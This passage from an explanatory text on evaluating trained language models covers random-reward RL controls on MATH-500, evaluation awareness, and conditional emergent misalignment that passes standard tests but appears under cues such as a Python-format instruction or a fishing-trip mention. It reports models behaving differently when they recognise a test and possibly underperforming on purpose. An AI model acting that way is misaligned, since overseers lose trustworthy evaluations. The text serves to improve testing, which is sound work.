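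| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the model must have already had much of the ability behind the 21.4-point gain. Its habit of writing code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code, explains part of the gain. Before training, 65% of its answers used code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, more than 90% of its answers used code.

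The switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If every answer had used code, and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen only from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points. Accuracy must also have risen for code answers, for the other answers, or for both.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can push the model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. In their account, clipping is slightly lopsided and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, gives two rival explanations. One is contamination, since Qwen can complete many MATH-500 problems from their openings. The other is that the model's general strength matters more than clipping, whose effect may be too small to explain the result. The review treats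 the question as open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers properly.

The gains were much smaller for other models and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, usually gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, which was newer than all the models, rewarding anything other than correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

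These results suggest a control for any reinforcement-learning experiment. The developer trains a second copy of the starting model on the same problems for the same number of steps, but gives it rewards that have nothing to do with the skill. Both copies then take the held-out tests:

$$\text{effect of the real reward}\approx \text{change with real reward}-\text{change with random reward}$$

For Qwen on MATH-500, this is $29.1-21.4=7.7$ points, about a quarter of the apparent gain. The arithmetic company can make the same comparison for harm. If its confidence score falls by 10 points with the arithmetic reward and by 9 with coin flips, the reward for correct sums probably isn't the main cause, and replacing it may not help.

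The subtraction doesn't separate real improvement from fake, because a user still benefits if random rewards make a model use an ability more reliably. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to find out what a model can already do. The control adds the noise of a second training run, so it needs several seeds as well. If a developer can't run the control with several seeds, repeating the experiment on a model from another family is a useful but less direct check.

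### When a model recognises a test

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because a test score is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model admits uncertainty at a rate $g_T$ when it recognises a test and $g_O$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test questions, its score is

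$$a\,g_T+(1-a)\,g_O$$

Suppose a model admits uncertainty 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If training raises the share of test questions it recognises from 10% to 50%, its score rises from 63% to 75%, but its users would see no improvement.

Training seems able to raise recognition. An online study, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, tested checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 444 harmful or adversarial requests. A second model looked for written reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Such remarks were common after supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference optimisation and then rose by about half, on average, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic requests, they at least doubled. Supervised fine-tuning probably taught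 the model directly to make these remarks, because they appeared in 21% of a sample of its safety-related training answers, but the later rise is harder to explain.

These remarks may have little effect on scores. The online study summarises earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 3% to 6% of replies mentioned a possible test, and those replies refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even with the highest figures, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about one point ($0.06\times 18$). Some of that rise may not come from recognising the test, since a blatantly harmful request makes both suspicion and refusal more likely. In eight open models, adding such remarks to the reasoning or removing them usually changed the answers very little.

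But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. At the best point in each model, a simple measure of this activity distinguished test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 70%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the measure hardly predicted which replies would contain such a sign.

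The internal measure might partly reflect style, because benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. For this reason, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats genuine awareness and reactions to format as separate possibilities. However, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal activity towards the test side of the measure made it mention tests more often. The measure therefore captures something that can influence what the model writes, but this doesn't establish that recognising a test changes the model's score.

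Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. For the main case studies in one of its audits, Anthropic chose conversations in which the model did not mention a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough.

A better control is to write each question in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that resembles a real user's message. If training improves behaviour only on the first form, a likely explanation is that the model recognises the test. Tests of self-knowledge are harder to write in the second form, because few users ask a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated awareness of being tested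 in its scenarios, so asking a model to examine itself may be a clue. The company could instead put a sum with a missing number in an ordinary conversation and see whether the model asks for it. Hard reasoning scores are less vulnerable to test recognition, since recognising a test doesn't supply the answers, although a model could still do worse on purpose.

### Side effects that appear only near a cue

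A test can also miss a side effect because none of its questions trigger it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, an especially harmful kind of side-effect generalisation.

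One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training examples with harmless ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem from standard tests without removing it. They fine-tuned two older OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

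| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Standard questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

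More questions of the standard kind would not have helped. If none of 800 answers (100 to each of eight questions) is misaligned, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but that bound does not apply to questions that mention the sea.

Further training on good examples didn't reliably solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained a coding cue. The researchers describe their experiments as small and artificial, and most developers don't knowingly train on harmful examples. But large training sets may contain a few bad examples among many good ones, and that kind of mix produced the hidden behaviour.

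To look for conditional side effects, developers can add cues from the training data to questions on other subjects. The arithmetic company might rewrite its confidence questions about history or medicine in the style of its two-step word problems, and compare the results with those from plainly worded versions. A model that has learned to bluff only in word problems would do worse on the rewritten questions. The company should use both versions, because resemblance to the training data weakens a test of ability, but some resemblance is necessary to find conditional side effects.

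A detector of bad behaviour can become less reliable even if developers keep it out of training. In a 2026 experiment, training against one detector sometimes weakened another that was never trained on.
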